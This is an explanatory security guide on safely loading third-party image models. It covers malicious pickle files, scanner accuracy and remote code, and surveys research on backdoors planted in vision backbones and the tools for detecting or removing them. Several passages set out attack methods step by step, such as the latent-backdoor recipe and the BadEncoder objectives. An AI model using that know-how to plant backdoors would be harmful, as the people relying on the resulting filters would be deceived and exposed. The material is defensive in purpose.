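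Both files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub showed these results as "Safe". The label can therefore mean that no scanner was able to check the file. The scanners also raised false alarms. They marked a Keras file as "Unsafe" because it contained a small custom function, although the function did nothing. Six files are too few to estimate how often the labels are wrong, and the scanners may have improved since 2025.

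The researchers also asked people how such labels affect them. The analysis covers only the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. These respondents looked at short programs that load someone else's model and rated how comfortable they would be running them.

| Setting | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on | Worried about hidden code when off | Worried about hidden code when on |
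|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 out of 10 | 7.8 out of 10 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch weights-only | 5.9 out of 10 | 7.0 out of 10 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

In addition, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

Some of the extra comfort is justified, because both settings do block attacks. The survey can't show how much of the rise from 4.5 to 7.8 came from the word "safe", since nobody rated the same setting under another name. Only eight respondents still worried about an attack that was possible at the time, and four of them were security specialists. The sample is also small and mostly expert. Of the 53 respondents, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in security, so the survey is weak evidence of how a web developer would react.

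### Code that comes with the model

Some models use layers that no standard library contains. Their publishers put Python files in the repository with the weights, and the user's computer must run these files to build the model. Hugging Face's library runs them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The files then run with all the user's permissions, even if the weights are in the safetensors format. The sample code on a model's page may already include this setting without a warning.

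*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, published in January 2026, counted the repositories with such code on five hosts.

| Host | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | about 69,000 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | about 193,000 |
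| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | about 2.1 million |

The researchers counted every repository in the OpenMMLab figure because OpenMMLab has its own library for loading models. PyTorch Hub downloads a repository and runs its loading code.

Someone who needs an image model from Hugging Face can usually refuse remote code, since 64.4% of the custom models there generate text. Refusing it is harder on the two smallest hosts, where every repository has custom code and a large share of the models are vision models. The marketplace's developer can load DINOv2 without remote code because Hugging Face's own library includes the code for it.

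The researchers also ran automatic checks on the custom code. One tool, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and in 12 of the 26 on PyTorch Hub, but 78% of its warnings on Hugging Face concerned a routine programming statement with little security risk. A search for known malware mostly turned up unusual file types and signs of simulated computers. The study is therefore good evidence that a lot of custom code is careless, but it does not show that much of it is malicious.

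None of the five hosts isolates the code while a model loads. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions before accepting them, Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, and the other three documented no scanning.

The study also covered 612 online discussions, in which many developers misunderstood the setting. Some thought it only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which fixes the version of the code that will run but doesn't stop it from running. A user who can't avoid remote code should still pin the revision, so that the code can't change after somebody has read it.

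### Better scanners, and watching a model as it loads

Most scanners search a file for function names and compare them with lists of dangerous or permitted functions. They flag some safe files and miss some malicious ones, because the same function can rebuild a layer in one file and steal a password in another. Researchers have published several ways to evade scanners, and an attacker can test a file against publicly available scanners before uploading it.

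Qin and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by examining how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then judges from the context whether they are a normal part of rebuilding the model. In tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The researchers assembled this collection themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so DITTO may be less accurate on other collections.

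Another approach is to open the model on an isolated machine and record what it does. Any program that reads a file, starts another program or contacts another computer has to go through the operating system, which can log the request. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which compares these requests with 195 patterns of attack. MOAT (Digregorio and colleagues, 2026) lists what each library normally does at each stage and flags everything else. A model that contacts a remote server while loading from a local file would stand out, however well its author had hidden the instruction.

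Both teams used nearly the same test collection, which allows a rough comparison with older tools:

| Tool | Method | Harmless models flagged or refused | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of functions | 16 of 252 | 5 of 84 |
| ModelScan | Lists of functions | 16 of 252 | 9 of 84 |
| ModelAudit | Rules for known dangers | 91 of 252 | 2 of 84 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Refuses all but simple data | 96 of 254 | 0 of 80 |
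| ModelShield | Watches behaviour | 0 of 252 | 37 of 84 |
| MOAT | Watches behaviour | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |

The results in the last two rows are better than they look, because many of the "malicious" files in the collection are demonstrations that only display a message. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful. MOAT's 21 misses also did no harm when its developers ran them, and if those files count as harmless, MOAT missed no malicious ones. But nine of ModelShield's misses show a real weakness of this approach. Those files needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked, so they did nothing there but could have worked on someone else's computer.

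False-alarm rates also depend heavily on which models are scanned. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 6.3% of the harmless models in this collection but 25.1% of 706 harmless models in a test by Qin and colleagues.

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 scanned there. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain it. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. They describe only two models from each period as real-world malware, so most of the others were probably tests or demonstrations. In a separate search, MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, and its developers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious.

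One of the real attacks used a file disguised as a small language model. When somebody opened it, it connected to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners caught it. Even a user who knows nothing about scanners could have noticed that the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, when its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights.

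The older scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 models, but this comparison favours ModelShield because it had picked out those 41. In a fairer check of 10,000 models, the older scanners together raised 565 alarms, of which eight were real, and ModelShield caught five of those eight. Using both kinds of tool would therefore catch more than either alone.

The 557 false alarms show why scanning is so difficult for hubs. If one model in 2,600 is malicious, 100,000 uploads contain about 39 malicious ones. A scanner that misses nothing and has DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would also flag about 700 harmless models, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. The marketplace's developer needs only one model and loses only the time it takes to find another file after a false alarm, so it makes sense to take every alarm seriously. This can become tedious with pickle files, because about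 a third of the 8,859 that had a Hugging Face scan result in Qin and colleagues' sample were labeled "caution".

A beginner is unlikely to run ModelShield or MOAT at home, but hubs could. ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model.

### The software around the weights

These checks cover the model file and any code that comes with it, but not the library that opens the file, which the developer also has to install. In December 2024, attackers broke into the release process of Ultralytics, the YOLO library, and published several malicious versions of the official package on the Python Package Index, where most Python users get their software. Those versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. A release meant to fix the problem also contained the miner.

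The attackers did not need to change the YOLO weights. A user who found the right publisher, pinned the model and checked its hash could still have installed the miner along with the library. Servers that always install the newest version of the library were the most exposed.

This complicates the advice to keep loaders up to date, since updating fixes the known flaws in an old version of Keras but a version released an hour ago may have unknown ones. A sensible compromise is to pin the library's version as well as the model's, and to update every month or so to a release that has been out for at least a week. If there is an urgent security fix, users have reason to update sooner, after reading the project's announcement.

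### A procedure for opening a model

1. Choose a safetensors file, or open a PyTorch file with `weights_only=True`. For a popular model such as DINOv2 this costs almost nothing. Some older or unusual models will fail to open, and the developer should then look for another file before considering turning the setting off.
2. Update the loading library and write down the version. This takes perhaps an hour each time, because a new version can break existing code and the developer has to check that the filter still works.
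3. Leave `trust_remote_code` off. This rules out some of the newest models, but few standard image classifiers.
4. Compare the file's size with what the description implies, and read the hub's scan result. This takes a few minutes, plus the time to find a replacement after an alarm.
5. Open anything that fails one of these steps in an isolated environment without credentials, or don't open it at all. Setting up the environment may take a beginner half a day the first time.

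An isolated environment is a real or simulated computer with nothing on it worth stealing. A virtual machine, which simulates a whole separate computer, is a good choice. A container is lighter and faster, but it shares the core of the host computer's operating system, so it provides weaker isolation. Kaggle, another model hub, lets users run code on its machines, which saves a beginner most of the setup. In each case, the developer should keep passwords, access tokens and customer data out of the environment, share no folders with it, and disconnect it from the internet once the download finishes.

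If the model works there, the developer can save its weights as a safetensors file, copy only that file out and delete the environment. The file can't contain executable code, though the weights themselves may still be bad. This method works only if a trustworthy library provides the model's architecture code, which the developer still needs.

A model that has to stay in pickle format should remain isolated after it goes into service. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 19 acted only when somebody used them, so a file can open without incident and run malicious code later. The marketplace's filter only has to receive a picture and return "allowed" or "banned", so it can run on a separate server that can't reach the customer database or the internet, though the marketplace then has a second server to maintain.

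The owner can check most of this without reading much code by asking the developer for the line that loads the model, the list of library versions, and a demonstration that the filter's server cannot open the customer database.

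## Checking for behaviour planted in the weights

Suppose the developer had taken a stranger's copy of DINOv2 instead of Meta's. The file holds only numbers and opens safely, and the finished filter does well on test photos. Weeks later, one seller's knives start to get through, and every photo of them has a small white square in the bottom right corner. The stranger had changed the weights so that the model gives any picture with the square the feature vector of a permitted product.

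### How the head inherits the error

The feature-matching attack altered the pixels of a knife photo until its features resembled a teapot's. A backdoor alters the backbone instead to produce the same match. The attacker does the computing once, before anyone downloads the model, and the seller then only has to paste the square into the photo.

As a toy example, suppose a backbone produces feature vectors with two numbers, and the developer trains a head on clean photos. The trained head uses the first number as the score for "allowed" and the second as the score for "banned".

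| Picture | Features from the honest backbone | Features from the backdoored backbone | Answer with the backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | Allowed |
| Knife | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | Banned |
| Knife with the white square | (1, 5) | (4.8, 1.2) | Allowed |

None of the developer's 5,000 photos contains the square, so both backbones give the same features for all of them, and training produces the same head in both cases. The head correctly treats (4.8, 1.2) as the features of something like a teapot. The mistake happens in the backbone, so retraining the head on more clean photos won't correct it.

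Full fine-tuning changes the backbone, but it corrects only errors that show up on the training photos, and a backdoor never causes one there. The backdoor disappears only if changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test photos don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. Even if the developer knew that it was a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in a picture of 32 × 32, there would be 512 possible patterns in 900 positions, or 460,800 combinations to try.

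### Four attacks from 2017 to 2021

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in models by adding altered pictures with false labels to the training data. In their first experiment, one bright pixel in the corner of a picture made a network label a handwritten digit as the next one up more than 99% of the time. On unaltered pictures, the network's error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% for a network trained without the altered pictures.

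They then used a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger for a model that recognises American traffic signs. Across three different stickers, between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker were labelled as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the planted behaviour. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

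Their last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives retraining for a new task. They took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final three layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The backdoor explains only part of that drop, because the accuracy of a model trained without it also fell, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore carried over, but its effect was fairly weak. The test counted any wrong label as a successful attack.

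A trigger can be a single ordinary photo with no visible mark added. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made small changes to selected weights until the backbone gave such a photo, and slightly noisy versions of it, features like those of a reference photo from another class. They did this separately for 100 photos in a system for recognising skin diseases, and 98% of the photos received the wrong diagnosis the researchers had chosen. Accuracy on other skin pictures differed from the unmodified system's by 0.3 percentage points.

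Across skin, speech and face recognition, the attack's success rate stayed above 96% even after long training that could change all the weights. In the speech system, the attack worked best when it changed a middle layer, because fine-tuning easily erased changes near the output, and changes near the input reduced accuracy.

On the marketplace, such a backdoor could let one particular knife photo through, and a moderator would find no sign of tampering because nobody had altered the photo. The attacker must choose the photo before releasing the model, but can choose more than one. In the skin experiments, planting ten photos at once still fooled the system on all ten in 90% of trials.

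An attacker may also want to target a class that the published model doesn't have, such as a person who will later work at the victim's company. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed "latent" backdoors for this purpose. The attacker prepares one in four steps:

1. Temporarily retrain the public model to recognise the future class, using a few dozen pictures of it.
2. Compute a small square pattern that gives other pictures similar features to that class at a chosen layer.
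3. Adjust the weights up to that layer to make the match closer.
4. Put the original head back, which removes the extra class from the model's list of labels.

The backdoor has no effect on the original task. It starts to work when a user trains a new head that includes the missing class. Yao and colleagues reached success rates of 96.6% on digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker doesn't need pictures from the user's own collection, since phone photos of American stop signs were enough to reach 100% on traffic signs. With just one picture of the target, the average success rate fell to between 46.6% and 92.4%, depending on the task.

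On three of the four tasks, ordinary accuracy was slightly higher with the backdoored backbone than with the clean one. On the fourth, faces, it was lower, at 91.8% compared with 97.4%. A developer who tried both backbones would have noticed that difference, but one with only the backdoored version would have had nothing to compare it with.

In the face experiment, training any layer before the one that held the latent backdoor reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. The attacker therefore recommends in the model's documentation that users freeze those earlier layers. Many honest publishers give the same advice, so it would not look suspicious.

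Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, extended these attacks to backbones that had learned without class labels, including CLIP. Their program starts with a clean backbone and changes its weights to achieve three things at once:

- Pictures with the trigger should get features like those of a reference photo from the class the attacker wants.
- The reference photo should keep the features it had in the clean backbone.
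- Ordinary pictures should also keep their original features.

The program measures how far the backbone falls short of each of the three aims and minimises the weighted total. In one test, the full method succeeded on 99.73% of pictures. Without the first aim, the success rate was 9.48%, and without the second it was 59.15%. Without the third, ordinary accuracy fell from about 76% to 50%, and the success rate fell to 9.09% because the damaged system no longer recognised the reference photo.

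Jia and colleagues also planted backdoors in published models from Google and OpenAI, using a white square as the trigger:

| Backbone and head | Task | Accuracy with the clean backbone | Accuracy with the backdoored backbone | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ImageNet model, trained head | Everyday objects | 95.66% | 95.68% | 99.99% |
| Google's ImageNet model, trained head | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 98.93% |
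| CLIP, trained head | Everyday objects | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |
| CLIP, trained head | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, typed class names | Everyday objects | 94.60% | 92.80% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, typed class names | Traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 99.82% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, which few users would investigate. The attack on CLIP also needed little data. OpenAI had trained the model on 400 million captioned pictures, but the researchers used only 50,000 small, unlabelled pictures and one reference photo for each task.

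The attack fails if the user's system misclassifies the reference photo. When the researchers tried three photos of trucks separately, the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker can collect several photos to make the attack more reliable. The downstream models all used frozen backbones, so these results don't show whether the backdoor would survive full fine-tuning.

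### Altered weights and poisoned training pictures

In the last three of these attacks, someone changes a finished model's weights and publishes the result. A user who downloads the original publisher's file avoids the altered copy. Jia and colleagues say their attack applies only when the user gets the backbone from an untrusted source.

An attacker can also poison an honest publisher's training data, for example through the websites where the publisher collects its pictures. The backdoor is then in the official model, so checking the hash and signature doesn't reveal it.

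Whether this is practical depends on what share of the training data an attacker must control. The digit backdoor in *BadNets* worked when 10% of the training pictures carried the trigger, and less is often enough. For a model trained on 400 million pictures, 10% would be 40 million, which an outsider could hardly get into the dataset. But 0.01% would be 40,000, which one person with a suitable program might manage.

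The 10% figure comes from a small set of labelled digits, so it is weak evidence about the minimum for a model trained on web pictures. Such a model has to learn rare objects from relatively few examples, and it could learn a rare trigger in the same way. An enormous training set therefore doesn't guarantee that a backbone is free of backdoors.

### Backdoors that survive full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive full fine-tuning, which until recently looked like a good defence against most backdoors planted in a backbone. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the backbone to imitate what users will do, then computes a trigger that works on these copies but not on the original. This trigger may change every pixel by a limited amount, rather than filling one corner.

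Next, the attacker trains the backbone on the trigger and the user's likely task at the same time. Before releasing the backbone, the attacker trains it one last time to suppress its response to the trigger. The response returns when the user fine-tunes the backbone, even if the user trains it only on clean pictures.

In a test with ResNet-50 and aerial photos, the trigger worked on 99.51% of pictures after the backdoor was planted, 0.01% after the suppression step, and 87.05% after the user's fine-tuning. Testing the published backbone would have revealed almost nothing, even with the correct trigger.

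Jin and colleagues attribute the recovery to the joint training, which ties the backdoor to features that the user's task also needs. Models that had learned the task better before release tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.54). Learning the task is not enough for the attack to work, since it failed when a simple pattern or random noise replaced the computed trigger.

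The researchers also gave the attacker and the user different collections of aerial photos. The attacker wanted the finished model to label pictures "parking lot".

| Backbone, fully fine-tuned | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures with the trigger labelled "parking lot" | Pictures of other places that the trigger switched to "parking lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% |
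| CLIP | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% |

The last column is the better measure because it leaves out pictures that would have received the label anyway. For CLIP, the result varied between runs by about 17 percentage points either way.

The choice of measure matters even more with two classes. In another test, the attacker wanted tissue images labelled "no tumour", much as a seller wants knives labelled "allowed". An older latent backdoor in ResNet-50 seemed to succeed on 57.02% of images, but it changed the answer on only 1.89% of those that showed a tumour. The new attack on DINOv2 changed the answer on 40.47% of tumour images. In the marketplace, a similar rate would let through about two in five knife photos with the trigger.

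The attacker has to guess the user's task and collect similar pictures. The trigger changed 45.22% of answers to the attacker's chosen digit when both attacker and user worked with photos of house numbers. The rate was only 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, even though the ten classes were the same. An attacker could plausibly expect somebody to build a filter for banned goods and could download plenty of product photos. A user with an unusual task would be much harder to target with this attack.

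Fine-tuning is therefore a partial defence. On the aerial photos, it reduced the latent backdoor in ResNet-50 to 0.14%, but it activated the newer attack. It also needs more data than many beginners have.

### Evidence from real use

All the backdoors described so far were planted by researchers in their own experiments. They show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone does it.

The searches of model hubs described earlier found dangerous files, but they don't answer that question either. Ali and Case's tool monitors requests to the operating system, and a backdoor in the weights causes none, because the computer does the same kind of arithmetic as it does for a clean model. Nguyen and colleagues' study covered only backdoors built into a model's architecture.

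The number of backdoored image models in real use is therefore unknown. It could be zero, but failing to find any with a search that can't detect this kind of backdoor isn't evidence that none exist.

### Tools for finding and removing backdoors

Several tools try to reconstruct the trigger. If a backbone has a backdoor like the white square, a small pattern is enough to give very different pictures almost the same features. In a clean backbone, the pattern would normally have to be much larger. DECREE, published in 2023, searches for such a pattern and flags the backbone if the pattern is unusually small. Neural Cleanse does something similar for a finished classifier, one class at a time.

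DeDe checks incoming pictures instead of the model. It trains a second network, called a decoder, to redraw a picture from its feature vector. If a trigger gives a knife photo the features of a teapot, the redrawn picture should look quite different from the original, and the system can reject the photo.

Other tools try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Fine-Pruning deletes parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary pictures, since the backdoor may depend on them. MIMIC uses distillation, training one network to reproduce another's output. It works with a clean reference backbone and decides what to carry over using mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one set of numbers from another.

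Jin and colleagues tested these tools against their own attack:

| Tool | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Flagged none of 5 published backbones and 1 of 5 fine-tuned models | The finished model and clean pictures |
| DECREE | Flagged none of either | The backbone's weights and clean pictures |
| DeDe | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures | A trained decoder and a check on every upload |
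| Fine-Pruning | Lowered the attack's success from 87% to 60% when used before fine-tuning | Clean pictures and further training |
| MIMIC | Lowered success to below 4%, but it rose to as much as 47% after fine-tuning | A reference backbone and further training |
| CLIP-Inspector | Flagged all 5 CLIP models and lowered success to 2.15% | A model based on CLIP |

DECREE fails here partly because the trigger is not compact. The pattern it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one. Neural Cleanse's single alarm is also unconvincing, because the class that the attacker had targeted was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar share of false alarms from this tool, so one alarm in five may mean nothing. The tool did not flag any of Jin and colleagues' ten clean models, but ten is a small sample.

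The older attacks defeat some of these tools as well. Neural Cleanse gives each classifier a score and flags those above 2. Jia and colleagues found scores between 1.25 and 1.94 for three classifiers built on their backdoored backbones. They also adapted a detector called MNTD, which learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. After training on 200 of each, MNTD was right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

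Removing a backdoor after fine-tuning is difficult. When the researchers pruned the fine-tuned model, the attack's success rate fell to 20%, but accuracy dropped from about 92% to 62%. Further training on clean pictures restored the accuracy but also raised the attack's success rate to 48%. A developer who repaired a model and then retrained it on new listings could unknowingly bring the backdoor back.

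MIMIC worked best with a reference backbone known to be clean. But a developer who has such a backbone could usually build the filter on it and discard the suspect one. MIMIC makes more sense when the suspect model has abilities that the clean one lacks.

Blurring every upload is simpler, and a beginner could do it, but it lowers accuracy too much. In Yao and colleagues' face experiment, blurring strong enough to bring the attack's success rate below 20% also brought ordinary accuracy below 65%.

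CLIP-Inspector is the encouraging exception. After the repair, the CLIP models were still right on 95.07% of ordinary pictures. But the tool works only on CLIP, and testing it on five models against one attack is little evidence that it would work against other attacks. Jin and colleagues also had to adapt it before they could use it in their experiment. All six tools need somebody who can run and modify research code, and most web developers can't be expected to do that.

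### What a non-expert can do

The most useful step is to get the backbone from its original publisher. If the developer needs a copy in another file format, somebody with basic programming skills can load both versions and compare the weights. A plain conversion should leave the weights unchanged, apart from any rounding that the copy's publisher has declared. Comparing accuracy would be much less reliable, since the backdoored CLIP and the original were almost equally accurate. None of this helps if the original publisher's training data was poisoned.

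The developer can also compare two independently trained models. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large image models tend to agree about which pictures are alike, even when trained separately and by different methods. A trigger planted in one backbone should have no special effect on another, so disagreement about a picture is a reason for suspicion.

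Feature vectors from two models can't be compared directly because they may have different lengths and their entries mean different things. Chen and colleagues therefore train a third network on clean pictures to give a low score when the two vectors come from the same picture and a high score when they come from different ones. If a trigger makes one model give a picture of a knife the features of a teapot, the two models' vectors should get a high score. The method needs no labels or examples of the trigger, and they tested it against more than ten attacks.

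The developer can do a simpler version of this without training a comparison network. They build a second filter by training a head on a different backbone with the same 5,000 photos. If the DINOv2 filter accepts a listing and the CLIP filter rejects it, a moderator looks at the photo.

Suppose each filter is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Then the first filter accepts and the second rejects about 4.75% of listings (0.95 × 0.05), or nine or ten in every 200. If that is too many, the site can limit the check to suspicious uploads, such as photos from new sellers or photos with the same odd mark in one corner.

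For a picture that still looks doubtful, the developer can use each backbone to find the ten most similar photos in the marketplace's own collection. If one backbone returns teapots and the other returns knives, something is wrong with the picture or with one of the models. This takes some programming but no knowledge of how to train a network. The comparison may also expose some adversarial examples, which the next section covers.

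Two models can still agree on a wrong answer. If both publishers collected pictures from the same poisoned websites, both models may have the same backdoor, so it is better to choose models with different publishers and different training data. Chen and colleagues' mathematical guarantee applies to features unrelated to the picture, but an attacker who knew about the check could give a banned knife the features of a permitted kitchen knife, which would look much less odd in the comparison than a teapot's.

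A specialist check is worth paying for when one error could do serious harm, as with a filter for weapons or a camera that opens a door. A university group or a security company could run several of the tools above. The owner should ask for tests of both the downloaded backbone and the finished model, because Jin and colleagues' backdoor was almost inactive until fine-tuning. The tests should also include a few models of the same type known to be clean, to show whether the tools raise alarms on those too. The specialist needs to test the finished model again after any retraining.

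Even a thorough check can't prove a model is clean. Each tool looks for certain signs, such as a compact trigger or a picture that doesn't match its features, and an attacker can design a backdoor that shows none of them. Nobody can test every possible picture. The specialist's report should name the kinds of backdoor the tests could have found, and the owner should treat all other kinds as untested.

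## Adapting and running the model so that the public copy helps an attacker less

Checking the file protects the marketplace from a doctored backbone, but the seller with the flick knife can still work from an untampered one. The developer can make that harder during training by moving the filter's weights away from the public ones or by starting from a backbone trained to resist attacks. Once the filter is running, they can alter each upload, use several models, reveal less to sellers and have people look at some of the pictures.

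### Full fine-tuning

The first defence is to fine-tune the backbone instead of freezing it, a choice the developer has to make anyway. Long training nearly stopped targeted attacks in the 2018 flower experiment, but a short tutorial run barely reduced them. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) help to explain why the protection is incomplete. They trained networks on small pictures of digits and everyday objects, starting either from random weights or from another network's weights. The fine-tuned networks better resisted a simple attack computed on themselves, but attack images computed on the original network carried over to them more easily than to networks trained independently.

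The researchers measure this with

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

Here a_w is a model's accuracy under an attack computed on the model itself, and a_b is its accuracy under an attack computed on the other network, in this case the public copy. Suppose a_w is 20%. If a_b is 80%, γ is 3, and the public copy is of little use to the attacker. If a_b is only 24%, γ is 0.2, and the public copy is almost as useful as the finished model.

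Training for longer to move a model away from the public weights can also make it easier to fool in other ways. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models' resistance to attack rose with accuracy at first, then declined as training continued. Adjusting the attention layers gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance than changing every weight or training only the head. To avoid the decline, a developer can save a copy of the model every few passes through the training data and use the tests in the next section to choose between the copies.

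### Pushing the features away from the public ones

In 2018, Wang and colleagues tried to create the distance deliberately. They took a finished model, unfroze all its layers and trained it again on the same photos. The program still minimised classification errors, but it also had to satisfy

Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (g(x) − g′(x)) ‖ > D

The sum runs over the training pictures x. The public backbone gives the features g(x), the retrained one gives g′(x), and D is the distance the developer wants. |W| lists how heavily the next layer uses each feature, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so changes to features that affect the answer count for more.

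On faces, this retraining cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.87%, while accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. Training took about two hours instead of several minutes. On irises, the targeted success rate fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. The test that identifies a backbone from a system's scores also failed on the retrained models. But untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises.

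Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, repeated the method on 83 faces and found a similar pattern. Targeted attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time and untargeted attacks 79.0%. They also found that the retraining sometimes doesn't suit small image collections. It also needs a custom training program, so most web developers would have to hire someone to do it.

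Untargeted attacks are harder to stop than targeted ones because any wrong answer counts as a success. In a system that recognises 65 people, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the other 64 scores higher than the person in the picture, while a targeted attack must give one particular person the highest score. Retraining the model makes it harder for an attacker to get the wrong answer they chose, but the model may still mistake the picture for a different wrong person.

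*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* argues that untargeted attacks often have little practical effect because the attacker cannot control the result. With the marketplace's two classes, though, any misclassified knife goes on sale. But an untargeted attack is less likely to push a picture into a single wrong class than into any of 64, so the seller's success rate against such a defence probably lies between the targeted and untargeted figures. Neither team tested its defence on two classes, so the developer should plan for the higher figure.

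### Backbones trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training itself. The program looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

F_θ is the model, x a training picture, y its correct label and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most harmful change δ within the budget ε. The outer minimum represents the defender. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how the program alternates between the two, first altering the pictures to raise the loss and then adjusting the weights using the altered pictures.

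Suppose that a model's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture, and that the weights have an average size of 0.001. An attacker who shifts every number by 8/255 of its range in the harmful direction lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, although no single pixel changes much. Ordinary training does little to discourage thousands of tiny weights, but adversarial training penalises them because the attacker can exploit them all at once.

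An inner search of ten rounds makes each weight update take about eleven times the usual computing. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes this as infeasible for users of large backbones, and instead proposes training a separate network that alters each picture before the backbone receives it. A shorter search may be enough for smaller models. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), searching for only one round lowered robustness by less than one percentage point at budgets up to 8, and by 3.2 points at 12.

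A beginner can avoid the training by downloading a backbone that someone else has already trained to resist attacks. FARE, for example, is a version of CLIP with this further training, and it needs the same computing power to run as the CLIP model it replaces. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares the two using typed class names, against an attacker who knew the whole model but could change each colour value by only 1 step out of 255.

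| Pictures | CLIP, ordinary pictures | FARE, ordinary pictures | CLIP, attacked pictures | FARE, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 collections | 62.54% | 58.29% | 7.85% | 30.86% |
| ImageNet | 67.41% | 54.90% | 3.78% | 25.97% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 84.71% | 84.57% | 12.02% | 52.85% |
| Car models | 42.81% | 47.33% | 0.20% | 14.04% |
| Satellite photos | 40.99% | 21.99% | 0.04% | 11.39% |

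FARE barely reduces accuracy on pets but cuts it by nearly half on satellite photos, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on product photos. The budget is also tiny compared with the 8 steps in most of the attacks described earlier. A stronger attack would probably lower the figures in the last column too. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a demanding set of attacks called AutoAttack, using the same budget, reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy to 0.05% across 14 collections.

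Hardening a model against larger changes lowers its accuracy more. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested versions of FARE and a similar model, TeCoA, built for a budget of 4. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photos, their accuracy was about 45 and 50 percentage points below that of ordinary CLIP. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of pictures used for hardening. Its own model, ΔCLIP, was adversarially trained from the start on varied data and was about as accurate as ordinary CLIP on clean pictures. Under attack, it was almost seven times as accurate as FARE at identifying car models. This suggests that a publisher with the resources to train the whole backbone this way can make it robust without losing much accuracy.

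All these models protect the part that processes images. If the marketplace also used CLIP to check listing titles, sellers could attack it through the wording as well. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that hardening the part of CLIP that processes text raised its accuracy on attacked text by more than 9.9 points for every model and dataset tested.

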